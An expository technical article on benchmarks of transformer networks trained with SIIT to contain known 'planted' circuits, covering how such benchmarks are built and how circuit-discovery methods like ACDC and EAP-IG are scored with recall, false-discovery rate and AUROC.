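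The map treats each attention head as a unit, so SIIT does not control whether a head performs its part of the task through the attention pattern it computes from queries and keys or through the values it moves. The planted circuit therefore specifies which heads take part, but not which of their query, key and value inputs matter.

To train a network, Gupta and colleagues generated between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs, ran the Tracr network on them to get the correct outputs, and set aside further inputs for validation. They began with 16 tasks and trained each network until it reached 100% on the validation inputs for both interchange intervention accuracy and strict interchange intervention accuracy. The strict measure is the share of cases in which resampling a component outside the map leaves the output unchanged. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics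 processor.

In a short experiment on four tasks, Gupta and colleagues got the best results when the strictness loss had half the weight of the other two losses. A lower weight reduced strict accuracy, while a higher one reduced ordinary intervention accuracy. No single weight is best for every task, though. Most of the 16 networks used 0.4 or 1, but the one for `frac_prevs` used 10.

Gupta and colleagues later added 69 networks, for which they adopted both of Anders and Garriga-Alonso's changes. The accuracies of these networks are very close to 100%, but often slightly below it. For instance, the network that counts how often each token occurs has an intervention accuracy of 99.92% and a strict accuracy of 99.62%.

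### What the benchmark contains

A network for indirect object identification (IOI) brings the total to 86, of which 85 are based on Tracr. Tan and colleagues, who used the released files, instead report 84 networks based on RASP programs and two versions of the IOI network. The difference may arise because Gupta and colleagues list a program that removes consecutive duplicates among both the original 16 tasks and the 69 later ones.

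Most of the circuits are tiny. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reports labels for every component of the circuits in the 84 RASP-based networks, which were made to test whether AI agents could explain what each component does. There are 163 components, an average of 1.94 per circuit, and the largest circuit has ten. Of these, 120 are MLPs and 43 are attention heads, so at least 41 circuits contain no attention head.

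Many of the programs use only elementwise operations, such as doubling a number, taking its cosine or checking whether it is prime, so they need no attention. A network trained to implement one of these programs can show whether a discovery method wrongly includes attention heads, but it reveals little about whether the method can follow information from one position to another.

The benchmark also has fewer distinct circuits than networks. Tan and colleagues wanted to train a discovery method on some of the networks and test it on others, so they looked for duplicates. They found one defective network and 48 whose circuits were identical to those of eight others, so 56 networks share eight circuits. The duplicates still have some value because their tasks and weights differ, but an average over all 84 networks gives a few simple circuits a great deal of influence.

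When Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the 17 networks that were public in 2024, they judged that some did not work as intended and others had memorized their answers. The five they considered most robust compute `frac_prevs`, compare the fractions of opening and closing brackets, classify tokens by frequency, remove consecutive duplicates, and extract unique tokens. All five tasks require a network to combine information from several positions.

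The high-level model doesn't have to come from RASP. For the IOI network, Gupta and colleagues reduced Wang and colleagues' circuit to three steps: duplicate-token detection, S-inhibition and name moving. Their name-mover step raises the scores of all names except the suppressed one. They trained a transformer with six layers and four heads per layer to follow these steps. The map assigns each step to a whole layer rather than to one head, so this network can't test whether a method picks the right heads within a layer. They applied the IIT and strictness losses only at the last token, where the model has to supply the name, and used an ordinary prediction loss for the rest of the sentence.

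### Testing whether strictness works

Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of networks on the same 16 tasks with the strictness weight set to zero, which is plain IIT. They then compared the effect of each node in the Tracr, IIT and SIIT networks. The effect of a node $V$ is the share of input pairs for which resampling it gives a wrong answer:

$$\mathrm{effect}(V)=\Pr_{b,s}\big[\mathrm{IntInv}(M,b,s,V)\neq y_b\big].$$

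For tasks with numerical outputs, a change counted if it was 0.05 or more. A node inside the circuit should have a large effect, and a node outside it should have none.

The IIT networks failed this test. Many nodes outside their circuits had large effects, even though the networks had perfect intervention accuracy on the validation inputs. So the problem in the $3x+2$ example arises in practice without anyone trying to cause it. In the SIIT networks, as in the Tracr ones, nodes outside the circuit had almost no effect. The largest effect was 9%, in `frac_prevs`. In 12 of the 16 tasks, every node outside the circuit had an effect that rounded to zero.

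The effects of nodes inside the SIIT circuits varied more. In 11 tasks, resampling any circuit node changed the answer essentially every time. But for the program that extracts unique tokens, half the circuit nodes had effects of 14% or less, and for the identity task, which copies its input, one circuit node had an effect of zero. The planted circuit includes that node because the compiled program uses it, but the trained network apparently does not. A discovery method that left the node out would lose recall, even if the omission were correct.

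Counting wrong answers is a fairly crude measure, since intervening on a node might change the output probabilities without changing the most likely answer. For tasks with categorical outputs, Gupta and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the correct answer, scaled so that 0 means the intervention did no harm and 1 means it did as much harm as running the network on the source input. On five randomly chosen tasks, this measure clearly separated the nodes inside the circuit from those outside it in the Tracr and SIIT networks, but not in the IIT networks.

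The comparison is strong evidence that plain IIT isn't enough to plant a circuit. It is weaker evidence that SIIT is enough, because it measures almost exactly what the strictness loss trains for, which is whether resampling a single node outside the circuit changes the answer. The networks weren't trained with mean ablation, but it gave nearly the same result, so the effect isn't specific to resampling.

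### Planting several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench network performs only one task, and its spare components are trained to do nothing useful. Language models use the same components for many tasks, and their neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the benchmark more like language models by planting several circuits in the same network.

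They wrote high-level models for four tasks by hand. Two of the tasks are deciding whether a string of brackets balances and whether it has more opening than closing brackets. The other two are removing consecutive duplicates and removing every token that has appeared before. They first trained a separate network on each task to check that a transformer could implement the circuit, then combined tasks and trained a single network on all of them.

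Each input to the combined network begins with a token that identifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it. The circuits share MLPs, but each has its own attention heads. Anders and Garriga-Alonso did not assign tasks to particular neurons within an MLP, because they wanted any polysemantic neurons to arise naturally during training.

This arrangement could be a harder test for circuit-discovery methods. On bracket tasks, the heads that remove duplicates should have no effect on the answer, but unlike the spare heads in InterpBench, they perform a real computation on other inputs. A method that selects heads because they are active, whether or not they affect the answer, might include them in the bracket circuit.

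Combining tasks also complicates interventions. Suppose the base is a string of brackets and the source is a string of letters. If the intervention swaps only the task identifier, the high-level model has to apply the letter task to brackets, which aren't in that task's vocabulary. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random ones from that vocabulary. They could have avoided the problem by swapping only between inputs from the same task, but then the head that reads the task identifier would have had nothing to learn from.

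A random string of brackets is almost never balanced, so a network trained on random strings can reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "unbalanced". Interventions on such strings would also rarely change the answer, so they would do little to train the network to use the circuit. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore built a dataset that included balanced strings and strings that were unbalanced in different ways.

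They trained and released the combined networks but did not test whether the neurons were polysemantic. They had hoped to use the networks to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into separate features, but ran out of time. They also note that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, the result would be hard to interpret, because the autoencoder might be at fault or SIIT might not have planted the features as intended.

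### Can the method scale?

Work since then has mostly reused SIIT for single circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes using it to train networks of different sizes to implement the same program, which provides pairs of networks known to share an algorithm. In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Gupta and colleagues still listed networks with many circuits as future work.

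Training can fail even for single circuits. Tan and colleagues trained networks with SIIT for their 30 TracrBench candidates, and 21 of the networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. The programs that remain are probably the easiest to plant, so a benchmark made this way may contain simpler circuits than the original set of programs.

Larger networks also have far more combinations of components to check. Eight components outside the circuit give 256 possible sets to resample, while 100 give about $10^{30}$. Random sampling avoids trying them all, but the fraction it covers shrinks rapidly as the number of components grows. On the project's web page, Gupta and colleagues report that it took a long time to make the method work even for Tracr programs, and conclude that the method doesn't scale. They add that builders would have to introduce some features of real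 networks artificially, such as superposition spread across several components.

Starting from a network that already performs many tasks might avoid some of this work. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suggest fine-tuning GPT-2 small so that nearly all of its computation for indirect object identification goes through the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. The result would resemble a mutant more closely than anything in InterpBench, since most of the network would still come from ordinary training. But the strictness loss would have to suppress the other components' contributions to this task without damaging their many other functions.

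## How do planted circuits give a method a recall and a false-discovery rate?

A planted circuit has known edges. Recall is the share of those edges that a discovery method returns, and the false-discovery rate is the share of returned edges that don't belong to the circuit. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues framed circuit discovery as classifying each edge as in or out of the circuit, although people had worked out the "right answer" for three of their five reference circuits by hand.

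### What carries over from mutation testing

| Mutation testing | Circuit discovery |
|---|---|
| seeded fault | planted circuit |
| test suite | discovery method |
| detection of the fault | recovery of the circuit |
| mutation score | recall |
| no counterpart | false-discovery rate |

The analogy with mutation testing is inexact because a test suite either detects a mutant or misses it, while a discovery method can recover part of a circuit. Benchmarks usually compute recall over the edges of one circuit. The closest equivalent of a mutation score would be the share of networks in which a method returns the whole circuit.

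The last row of the table shows a bigger difference. A mutation score measures only recall, because mutation testing cannot produce false alarms. The tool compares each mutant with the original program, so if a test gives a different result, the seeded fault changed the program's behaviour. A discovery method, however, can return edges that are not in the circuit, and one that returns every edge in the network has perfect recall. A planted circuit reveals these false discoveries because it also labels everything outside the circuit.

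### Counting the edges

Suppose a network has 200 edges, and 20 of them form the planted circuit. A method returns 25 edges, of which 18 are in the circuit.

| | Returned | Left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the circuit | 18 (true positives, TP) | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 20 |
| Outside the circuit | 7 (false positives, FP) | 173 (true negatives, TN) | 180 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

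$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}=\frac{18}{20}=0.90,\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}=\frac{18}{25}=0.72,$$

$$\text{FDR}=\frac{FP}{TP+FP}=\frac{7}{25}=0.28,\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}=\frac{7}{180}\approx 0.04.$$

Precision and the false-discovery rate (FDR) always add up to 1. The FDR is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate because both have the number of false positives as the numerator. The FDR divides it by the number of edges the method returned, while the false-positive rate divides it by the number of edges outside the circuit. Here the method returned only 4% of the edges outside the circuit, but those edges make up 28% of its answer.

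Papers don't always use these names the same way. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts missed and spurious edges separately for three methods on InterpBench, and most of the errors are missed edges. It reports a "false-negative rate" of 1.90 for one method. A proportion can't exceed 1, so this is presumably the average number of edges the method missed per network.

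Their main measure, the structural Hamming distance, is the number of missed edges plus the number of spurious ones. The method in the example would score 2 + 7 = 9. A method that returned 11 true edges and no spurious ones would also score 9, with a recall of 0.55 and an FDR of zero. The total can't replace the two separate counts, because someone who wants a complete circuit would prefer the first method, while someone who wants to trust every edge would prefer the second.

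The counts also depend on what qualifies as one edge. An attention head has separate inputs for queries, keys and values, and a method may score each of them. InterpBench's evaluation merges the three into one connection to the head, and Tan and colleagues did the same to make their results comparable. A method got credit for a connection if it picked any of the three inputs, so a high recall doesn't show whether it found the right kind of input.

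### Scoring a ranking

Many methods give each edge a score and leave the researcher to choose a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off can only raise recall and the false-positive rate or leave them unchanged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the cut-off varies, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a random circuit edge scores higher than a random edge outside the circuit, with ties counting as half:

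$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|C|\,|N|}\sum_{e\in C}\sum_{f\in N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_e>s_f]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_e=s_f]\Big).$$

Here $C$ is the set of edges in the circuit, $N$ is the set of edges outside it, $s_e$ is the score of edge $e$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The method in the example returned an unranked list of 25 edges, which is equivalent to scoring those edges 1 and the rest 0. Pairing each of the 20 circuit edges with each of the 180 other edges gives 3,600 pairs. The circuit edge scores higher in 18 × 173 = 3,114 pairs, the other edge scores higher in 2 × 7 = 14, and the remaining 472 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (3,114 + 236)/3,600, or 0.93.

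That calculation is equivalent to joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines. Conmy and colleagues used pessimistic steps, in which recall doesn't rise until the next measured point. The same list scores only 0.9 × (1 − 7/180), or about 0.87, by their rule. Tan and colleagues measured the curve at ten fixed circuit sizes, and the ranking of the methods changed when they used every available cut-off instead. AUROCs from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers drew the curves the same way.

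### When true edges are rare

In the example, one edge in ten belongs to the circuit. Suppose the method runs on a network with 20,000 edges, of which only 20 are true, and its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. It still returns 18 true edges, but it also returns 7/180 of the 19,980 edges outside the circuit, which is 777 false edges. Its FDR is therefore 777/795, or about 0.98.

The general formula takes one step. Let a network have $M$ edges, and let $\pi$ be the share of them in the circuit. A method with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ returns $r\pi M$ true edges and $f(1-\pi)M$ false ones. The size of the network cancels out:

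$$\text{FDR}=\frac{f(1-\pi)}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

So a larger network isn't a problem in itself. What matters is the share of true edges. Dividing false edges by true ones makes this easier to see:

$$\frac{\text{false edges returned}}{\text{true edges returned}}=\frac{f}{r}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

When $\pi$ is small, reducing the circuit's share tenfold produces about ten times as many false edges for each true one. To keep an FDR of 0.28 in the 20,000-edge network, the method could still return only seven false edges, as before, so its false-positive rate would have to fall from about 1 in 26 to 1 in 2,854.

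Medical screening has the same difficulty. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* describes a test for mild cognitive impairment that detects 80% of people with the condition and clears 95% of people without it. About 1% of the whole population has the condition, so among 10,000 people the test would detect 80 of the 100 who have it and wrongly flag 495 others. About 86% of the positive results would be false. Among people over 60, the test is equally accurate, but the share of positive results that are false would fall to 54% because about 5% of that group has the condition.

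Circuits also vary in the share of a network's edges they contain. In the networks that Tan and colleagues used for testing, the median planted circuit contained 5.7% of the edges. Conmy and colleagues' search for the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small kept 68 of about 32,000 edges (0.2%), and they count 1,041 edges (3.3%) in the circuit for indirect object identification. The table shows what the FDR would be in each case if recall stayed at 0.90 and the false-positive rate at 7/180.

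| Circuit | Share of true edges | FDR |
|---|---|---|
| 200-edge example | 10% | 0.28 |
| Median planted circuit | 5.7% | 0.42 |
| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 small | 3.3% | 0.56 |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 0.2% | 0.95 |
| 20,000-edge example | 0.1% | 0.98 |

The two rows for GPT-2 small are only illustrations, because nobody knows how many edges the true circuits have. But they show that a method could have very different FDRs on two tasks in the same network, even if it handled individual edges equally well on both.

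A method can have a high AUROC and still return many false edges. The method that Tan and colleagues selected had a median AUROC of 0.946, but its median precision was only 0.534 when it could return no more edges than the planted circuit contained. Nearly half the edges in a typical answer were wrong, even though the circuits were not especially sparse.

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends plotting precision against recall when one class is much rarer than the other. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the share of true edges, but its precision equals that share. A precision of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance if half the edges are true, but excellent if only one in a thousand is. Papers that report precision or FDR need to report the share of true edges too.

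Recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC don't depend directly on $\pi$. If a method scores edges in a naturally trained network much as it does in planted ones, the values of these three measures may carry over. The FDR would still change unless the share of true edges were also the same.

Only experiments can show whether the scores do behave similarly, and the false-positive rate could move either way. A larger network may contain many edges that have no effect on the task and that any reasonable method would reject. If all 19,800 extra edges in the example were like that, the method would still return only seven false edges. Its false-positive rate would drop to 0.035%, its AUROC would rise to 0.95, and its FDR would stay at 0.28. But a naturally trained network may also have many components with small effects that are hard to classify, which could make both kinds of error more common.

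### From seeded faults to an estimate of the real ones

A mutation score describes a test suite, while error seeding uses the same kind of count to estimate how many real, or native, faults a program contains. In a 1981 report, the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS) traces the formula to work by H. D. Mills in 1972.

Suppose a tester seeds $S$ faults, and the tests find $s$ of them along with $n$ native faults. If the tests find native faults as readily as seeded ones, they have found about the same share of both. The estimated number of native faults is then

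$$\hat N=n\div\frac{s}{S}=\frac{nS}{s}.$$

If testers seed 100 faults and find 80 of them, along with 40 native faults, they estimate that there are 40 × 100/80 = 50 native faults in total, so ten remain. This is the same calculation as for the tagged chub, and it has the same weakness. If native faults are only half as easy to find as seeded ones, the tests found only 40% of them. The true total is then 40/0.4 = 100, and 60 remain. The testers can't detect this error from the counts, which are the same in both cases.

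The estimate therefore assumes that seeded and native faults are equally detectable. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested this assumption in an experiment with 17 Pascal programs. Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) replaced the assumption with a known ratio between the two detection rates and examined how much the result depends on it. If $\rho$ is the detection rate for native faults divided by the rate for seeded ones, the simple estimate becomes $nS/(\rho s)$. Finding $\rho$ is hard without already having a good sample of native faults.

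When the tests find every seeded fault, Mills's method also gives a level of confidence that the program has no more than $E$ native faults, provided the tests haven't already found more than that:

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{S}{S+E+1}.$$

Suppose a program has 99 seeded faults and one native fault, and testing uncovers them in random order. The chance that the native fault comes last is 1 in 100. If the tests find all 99 seeded faults and nothing else, a tester can therefore be 99% confident that there are no native faults. With nine seeded faults, the same result gives only 45% confidence (9/20) that there are at most ten native faults. Random order again assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, but a native fault that is unusually hard to find will tend to come last.

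A variant of the method needs no seeding. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 Polytechnic Institute of New York report for the US Air Force, describes two people who debug the same program independently. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 25, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25/6, or about 83. With five in common the estimate would be 100, and with four, 125. The overlap has to be a whole number, so when counts are small the estimate changes in large steps.

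According to the Polytechnic Institute report, the estimate is likely to be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to find, because both people find the same easy ones and the overlap is large. It is likely to be too high if the two people use different techniques, because they tend to find different faults and the overlap is small.

One could try the same thing with two circuit-discovery methods on a naturally trained network. However, most such methods either ablate components or approximate ablation with gradients, so they probably miss many of the same edges, which would make the estimated circuit too small. False edges would also distort the counts. A programmer can usually confirm a suspected fault by examining the code, but nobody has an equally reliable way to confirm that an edge belongs to a learned circuit.

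If planted circuits gave reliable values for recall and the false-positive rate, one could correct for false edges. A method that returns $R$ edges from a network with $M$ edges and $T$ true ones satisfies $R=rT+f(M-T)$, and so

$$T=\frac{R-fM}{r-f}.$$

In the 20,000-edge example, the method returned 795 edges, and the formula correctly gives 20 true edges. If the assumed false-positive rate were 0.0380 instead of 0.0389, the formula would give about 41. When true edges are rare, nearly all of $R$ is false positives, so a tiny error in $f$ causes a large error in the estimated number of true edges.

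### How many networks are enough?

Sixteen networks with 20 true edges each don't provide 320 independent tests, because one mistake can cause others. If ACDC wrongly deletes the only edge out of an attention head, the edges into that head can no longer affect the output, so ACDC will delete them too and can lose a whole branch of the circuit. A badly chosen threshold or set of prompts can also affect every edge in a network at once. The sample size for estimating a method's reliability is therefore the number of networks rather than the number of edges.

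Suppose a method recovers the whole circuit in all 16 networks. If its true success rate on networks of this kind is $p$, the chance of such a result is $p^{16}$. This equals 5% when

$$p=0.05^{1/16}\approx 0.83.$$

Even if a method succeeds every time, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is only about 0.83. Treating the 320 edges as independent would give a lower bound of 0.99 for recall, which is far too optimistic.

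| Networks fully recovered | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 of 16 | 0.74 |
| 16 of 16 | 0.83 |
| 29 of 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

Repeating the search on the same network doesn't add a new unit to the sample. Yin and colleagues ran each of three methods three times, and on 11 of 16 networks no method's error count changed between runs. Tan and colleagues correctly averaged over five random seeds within each network before summarizing across networks.

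Similar networks provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. After removing duplicates, Tan and colleagues used 41 networks, but these formed only 23 groups of related programs or circuits. A perfect record would give a lower bound of 0.93 if all 41 networks were independent, or 0.88 if each group counts once. Both bounds apply only to networks built in a similar way, because planted networks are not a random sample of naturally trained ones, however many there are.

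Because circuits differ in size, averaging recall over networks can give a different result from pooling their edges. The planted circuits in Tan and colleagues' test networks ranged from two edges to 66. Recall on a two-edge circuit can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If a method finds both of those edges and 33 of the 66, its mean recall over the two networks is 0.75, but its recall over all 68 edges is 0.51. The mean measures how well the method does on a typical network, while the pooled figure depends mostly on the largest circuits.

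Comparisons between methods should also use the network as the unit. A simple way is to count the networks on which method A beats method B. If the two were equally good and never tied, A would win on at least 12 of 16 networks about 4% of the time and on at least 11 about 11% of the time. Winning on 11 of the 16 networks is therefore weak evidence that A is better.

### Networks without the mechanism

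Every InterpBench network contains a planted circuit. The benchmark can therefore measure how many extra edges a method returns, but not whether the method would report a circuit in a network without the planted mechanism. Such networks would serve as negative controls. Mutation testing already includes a negative control, because the tests must pass on the original program before anyone runs them on the mutants.

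A control has no true edges, so recall and AUROC are undefined and every edge a method returns is false. The share of false edges is 1 whenever the method returns anything, so the useful measure is how often that happens. Statisticians usually define the FDR as an expected proportion, and *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* notes that when every null hypothesis is true, the FDR equals the chance of making at least one false discovery. In a trial where no treatment works, for example, this is the chance of recommending at least one of them.

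That equality holds only if an empty circuit counts as having an FDR of zero. Tan and colleagues instead give an empty circuit a precision of zero, which amounts to an FDR of 1. Their rule makes sense for a network that contains a circuit, but it would penalize the correct answer on a control.

Building a control is difficult because even an untrained network, which lacks the planted mechanism, produces output that depends on its input. Some of its edges therefore affect the output, and ACDC could correctly return them. Counting those edges as false discoveries would repeat the mistake made with the $3x+2$ network, where the benchmark penalizes a method for finding a real effect.

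The control therefore has to remove the effect that the method measures. For example, a network might compute the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x". If two prompts differ only in whether certain other tokens are "a" or "c", the right answer is the same for both. If training has succeeded, swapping an activation from one prompt into the other should leave the output unchanged, so a method should return nothing. The same network could act as a positive test with one set of prompts and a negative control with another.

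Such controls suit only methods that can return an empty circuit. ACDC can do so because it has a threshold. A method that ranks the edges and keeps the top 5% will always return something, so it would need an absolute cut-off for the test to be of much use. Researchers could use the controls to help set that cut-off, raising it until the method rarely returned anything on them, and then measure how much recall the method had lost on the planted circuits.

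With only 16 independent controls, a method that returns nothing on every one could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, at one-sided 95% confidence.

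## How well do current methods recover planted circuits?

Most papers that test discovery methods on planted circuits report AUROC. Two studies tested both ACDC and a gradient-based method called EAP-IG, and the two methods ranked at or near the top each time. In the more recent study, their median AUROCs were almost 0.98. But when a method may return only as many edges as the planted circuit contains, even the best methods typically find less than 60% of the circuit.

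### How the methods search

Each method needs a set of clean prompts, on which the network performs the task, and a set of corrupted prompts, on which the right answer is different or the task is absent. The methods aim to find the edges where replacing the clean value with the value from a corrupted prompt changes the network's output.

ACDC makes that replacement for one edge at a time, working backwards from the output. If $G$ is the full network, $H$ the subgraph that remains so far and $H'$ the same subgraph without the edge under test, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

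$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H')-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. For numerical outputs, a distance between the outputs replaces the KL divergence. Each test starts from what the earlier deletions left, so the order of the tests can affect the result. Conmy and colleagues work from later layers to earlier ones and note one case in which it did. The search is slow because it runs the network at least once per edge and each decision depends on the ones before it.

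Subnetwork probing considers all the components together. It gives each node a mask value between 0 and 1, which mixes the node's clean activation with its corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full network's, while a penalty of adjustable strength $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0. The method then rounds every mask to 0 or 1. An edge version learns one mask per edge instead.

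To compare the node version with the others, Gupta and colleagues count an edge as returned if the method keeps the nodes at both ends. This puts the node version at a disadvantage. If the true circuit is a chain in which A feeds B and B feeds C, a method that keeps exactly those three nodes is also counted as returning the edge from A to C, so one of its three edges is false.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from a single gradient. If edge $e$ carries the message $m_e$ into the input $u$ of the receiving node, and $L$ measures performance on the task, the estimate is

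$$\mathrm{EAP}(e)=\big(m_e^{\text{corrupted}}-m_e^{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L\,\Big|_{\text{clean}}.$$

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, the change in the message multiplied by the slope of $L$ at the clean prompt. It needs only one run on each prompt and one backward pass, however many edges the network has. KL divergence from the network's own clean output would not work as $L$. It is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its slope there is zero and every edge would score zero. Gupta and colleagues used cross-entropy or absolute error for EAP instead.

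A slope at one point can be misleading when the network responds in a curve. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the slope over $Z$ points on the way from the clean state to the corrupted one:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(e)=\big(m_e^{\text{corrupted}}-m_e^{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top}\,\frac1Z\sum_{k=1}^{Z}\nabla_u L\,\Big|_{k/Z}.$$

One version interpolates the network's inputs and takes about $Z$ times as much compute as EAP. Another interpolates the activations layer by layer and takes even more.

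The methods give different results on a small example in which two edges carry the numbers $a$ and $b$ into a node that outputs $\min(a+b,1)$. Both numbers are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so either edge alone is enough to produce the clean output of 1.

| Method | Edge a | Edge b |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each edge alone | no effect | no effect |
| ACDC, testing a first | deleted | kept |
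| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG with five points | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Replacing one edge leaves the output at 1, so a method that tests edges separately misses both. ACDC deletes a, which makes b essential, so it keeps b and has a recall of 0.5. The subnetwork probing objective also favors dropping one edge, since a single open mask gives the right output at a lower penalty. EAP measures the slope at $a+b=2$, where the output is flat. EAP-IG lowers a and b together, and at three of its five points their sum is below 1 and the slope is 1. With more points, both scores approach −0.5, an equal split of the total effect of −1.

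Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two edges as the effect of replacing both minus the sum of the effects of replacing each alone. In the example it is −1. They prove that, for small changes $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$ to the same input of a smooth network, the interaction is approximately $\Delta m_1^{\top}Q\,\Delta m_2$, where $Q$ contains the second derivatives of the task measure. EAP uses only first derivatives, so it omits this term. EAP-IG can capture some of it, but spreads it over the scores of single edges.

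### The first comparison, in 2023

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing and with a method that keeps the components with the highest gradient-based importance scores. Their reference circuits included the three found by hand and two from Tracr programs, one that computes the fraction of tokens equal to "x" and one that reverses a list.

ACDC had a larger area under the ROC curve than both other methods on indirect object identification (IOI), Greater-Than and list reversal. This is weak evidence that ACDC is better, since a method would beat an equally good one in at least three of five comparisons half the time. Gupta and colleagues later described ACDC and subnetwork probing as about equally good in this comparison.

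The settings seem to have mattered at least as much as the choice of method. ACDC did poorly on both Tracr programs when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts. When it replaced them with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly (a recall of 1 and a false discovery rate of 0) at every threshold above zero. ACDC did well on a Python documentation completion task when it optimized the task's own measure, but on IOI it did worse with the logit difference than with KL divergence.

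A search that tries to preserve a high logit difference can miss the IOI circuit's negative name movers. These heads push against the right answer, so removing them improves the logit difference. ACDC did find them when it used KL divergence, but only at very small thresholds.

Some apparent mistakes may also have been faults in the reference circuit. Gupta and colleagues resampled each node of GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI prompts. Resampling the first layer's MLP had an effect of 0.999, close to the maximum of 1, while the median for nodes in the hand-found reference circuit was 0.014. That circuit omits this MLP because Wang and colleagues hadn't studied it, so a method that included it would be marked wrong.

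As something like a negative control, Conmy and colleagues also ran the methods on a "reset" network, which lacked the trained network's ability to continue a repeated sequence. All the methods matched the trained network's output better than the reset network's. But subnetwork probing and the gradient-based ranking could still find subgraphs that reproduced the reset network's output fairly well, especially with zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

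### Sixteen planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues used InterpBench for a larger comparison, running ACDC, both versions of subnetwork probing, EAP, and EAP-IG with ten points on its 16 main networks. They varied the threshold or penalty to draw a ROC curve for each network, then compared the methods by AUROC. Because AUROC summarizes performance across settings, their results don't show how many false edges a user would get at any one setting.

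The table gives a p-value and an effect size for the main comparisons. The effect size is the probability that the first method's AUROC on one randomly chosen network is higher than the second method's on another, so 0.5 means no difference. Gupta and colleagues treat values above 0.56 as small effects and values above 0.71 as large ones.

| Comparison | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC and EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
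| ACDC and node subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| ACDC and edge subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| ACDC and EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| EAP-IG and edge subnetwork probing | 0.31 | 0.514 |

ACDC clearly outperforms the node version of subnetwork probing, a result the 2023 comparison had not shown. Part of that lead probably comes from the rule that turns nodes into edges, since ACDC's lead over the edge version, which doesn't need the rule, is much smaller.

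Gupta and colleagues report using an unpaired test, the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney U-test. With 16 networks per method, that test would give a p-value of about 0.02 for an effect size of 0.742, not the reported 0.0004. Several of their p-values are exact multiples of $1/2^{16}$, which fits a signed-rank test that compares the two methods on the same network. A paired test suits this design better because some networks are harder than others for every method. It can also detect a small but consistent lead, which explains how ACDC could differ significantly from edge subnetwork probing with an effect size of only 0.541.

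Comparing five methods in pairs takes ten tests, so some low p-values could arise by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by ten, to 0.005. At that threshold, ACDC's leads over EAP and node subnetwork probing remain significant, but its lead over edge subnetwork probing does not.

The data are compatible with EAP-IG and ACDC being equally good on these tasks, and also with ACDC being somewhat better. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because the difference isn't significant (p = 0.099), but this doesn't follow, since a moderate difference could easily produce that p-value with 16 networks.

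Every method except EAP beat ACDC in Case 33, which checks whether each token's length is odd or even. Gupta and colleagues left the reason for future work. The program works on each token separately and needs no attention, so its planted circuit is presumably very small. In a very small circuit, a single misplaced edge can change the AUROC a lot.

Plain EAP did badly, which Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute to very small gradients in these networks. The same gradients did not seem to harm EAP-IG.

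### Training a network to recognize circuits

The methods described so far analyze each network from scratch. Tan and colleagues instead used planted circuits as training data. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), trains a graph neural network to predict which edges belong to a circuit, then applies it to networks outside its training set.

GCL receives six vectors for each edge. Three describe the nodes at its ends: the sending node's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the gradient at the receiving node. The other three are the messages the edge carries on the two prompts, and the gradient translated back into the sending node's coordinates. GCL then builds a second graph in which every edge of the transformer is a node, and links two of these nodes when one edge leads into the other. Linked nodes exchange information over several steps (message passing). GCL then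 gives each edge a probability of being in the circuit, and training compares these probabilities with the planted circuit.

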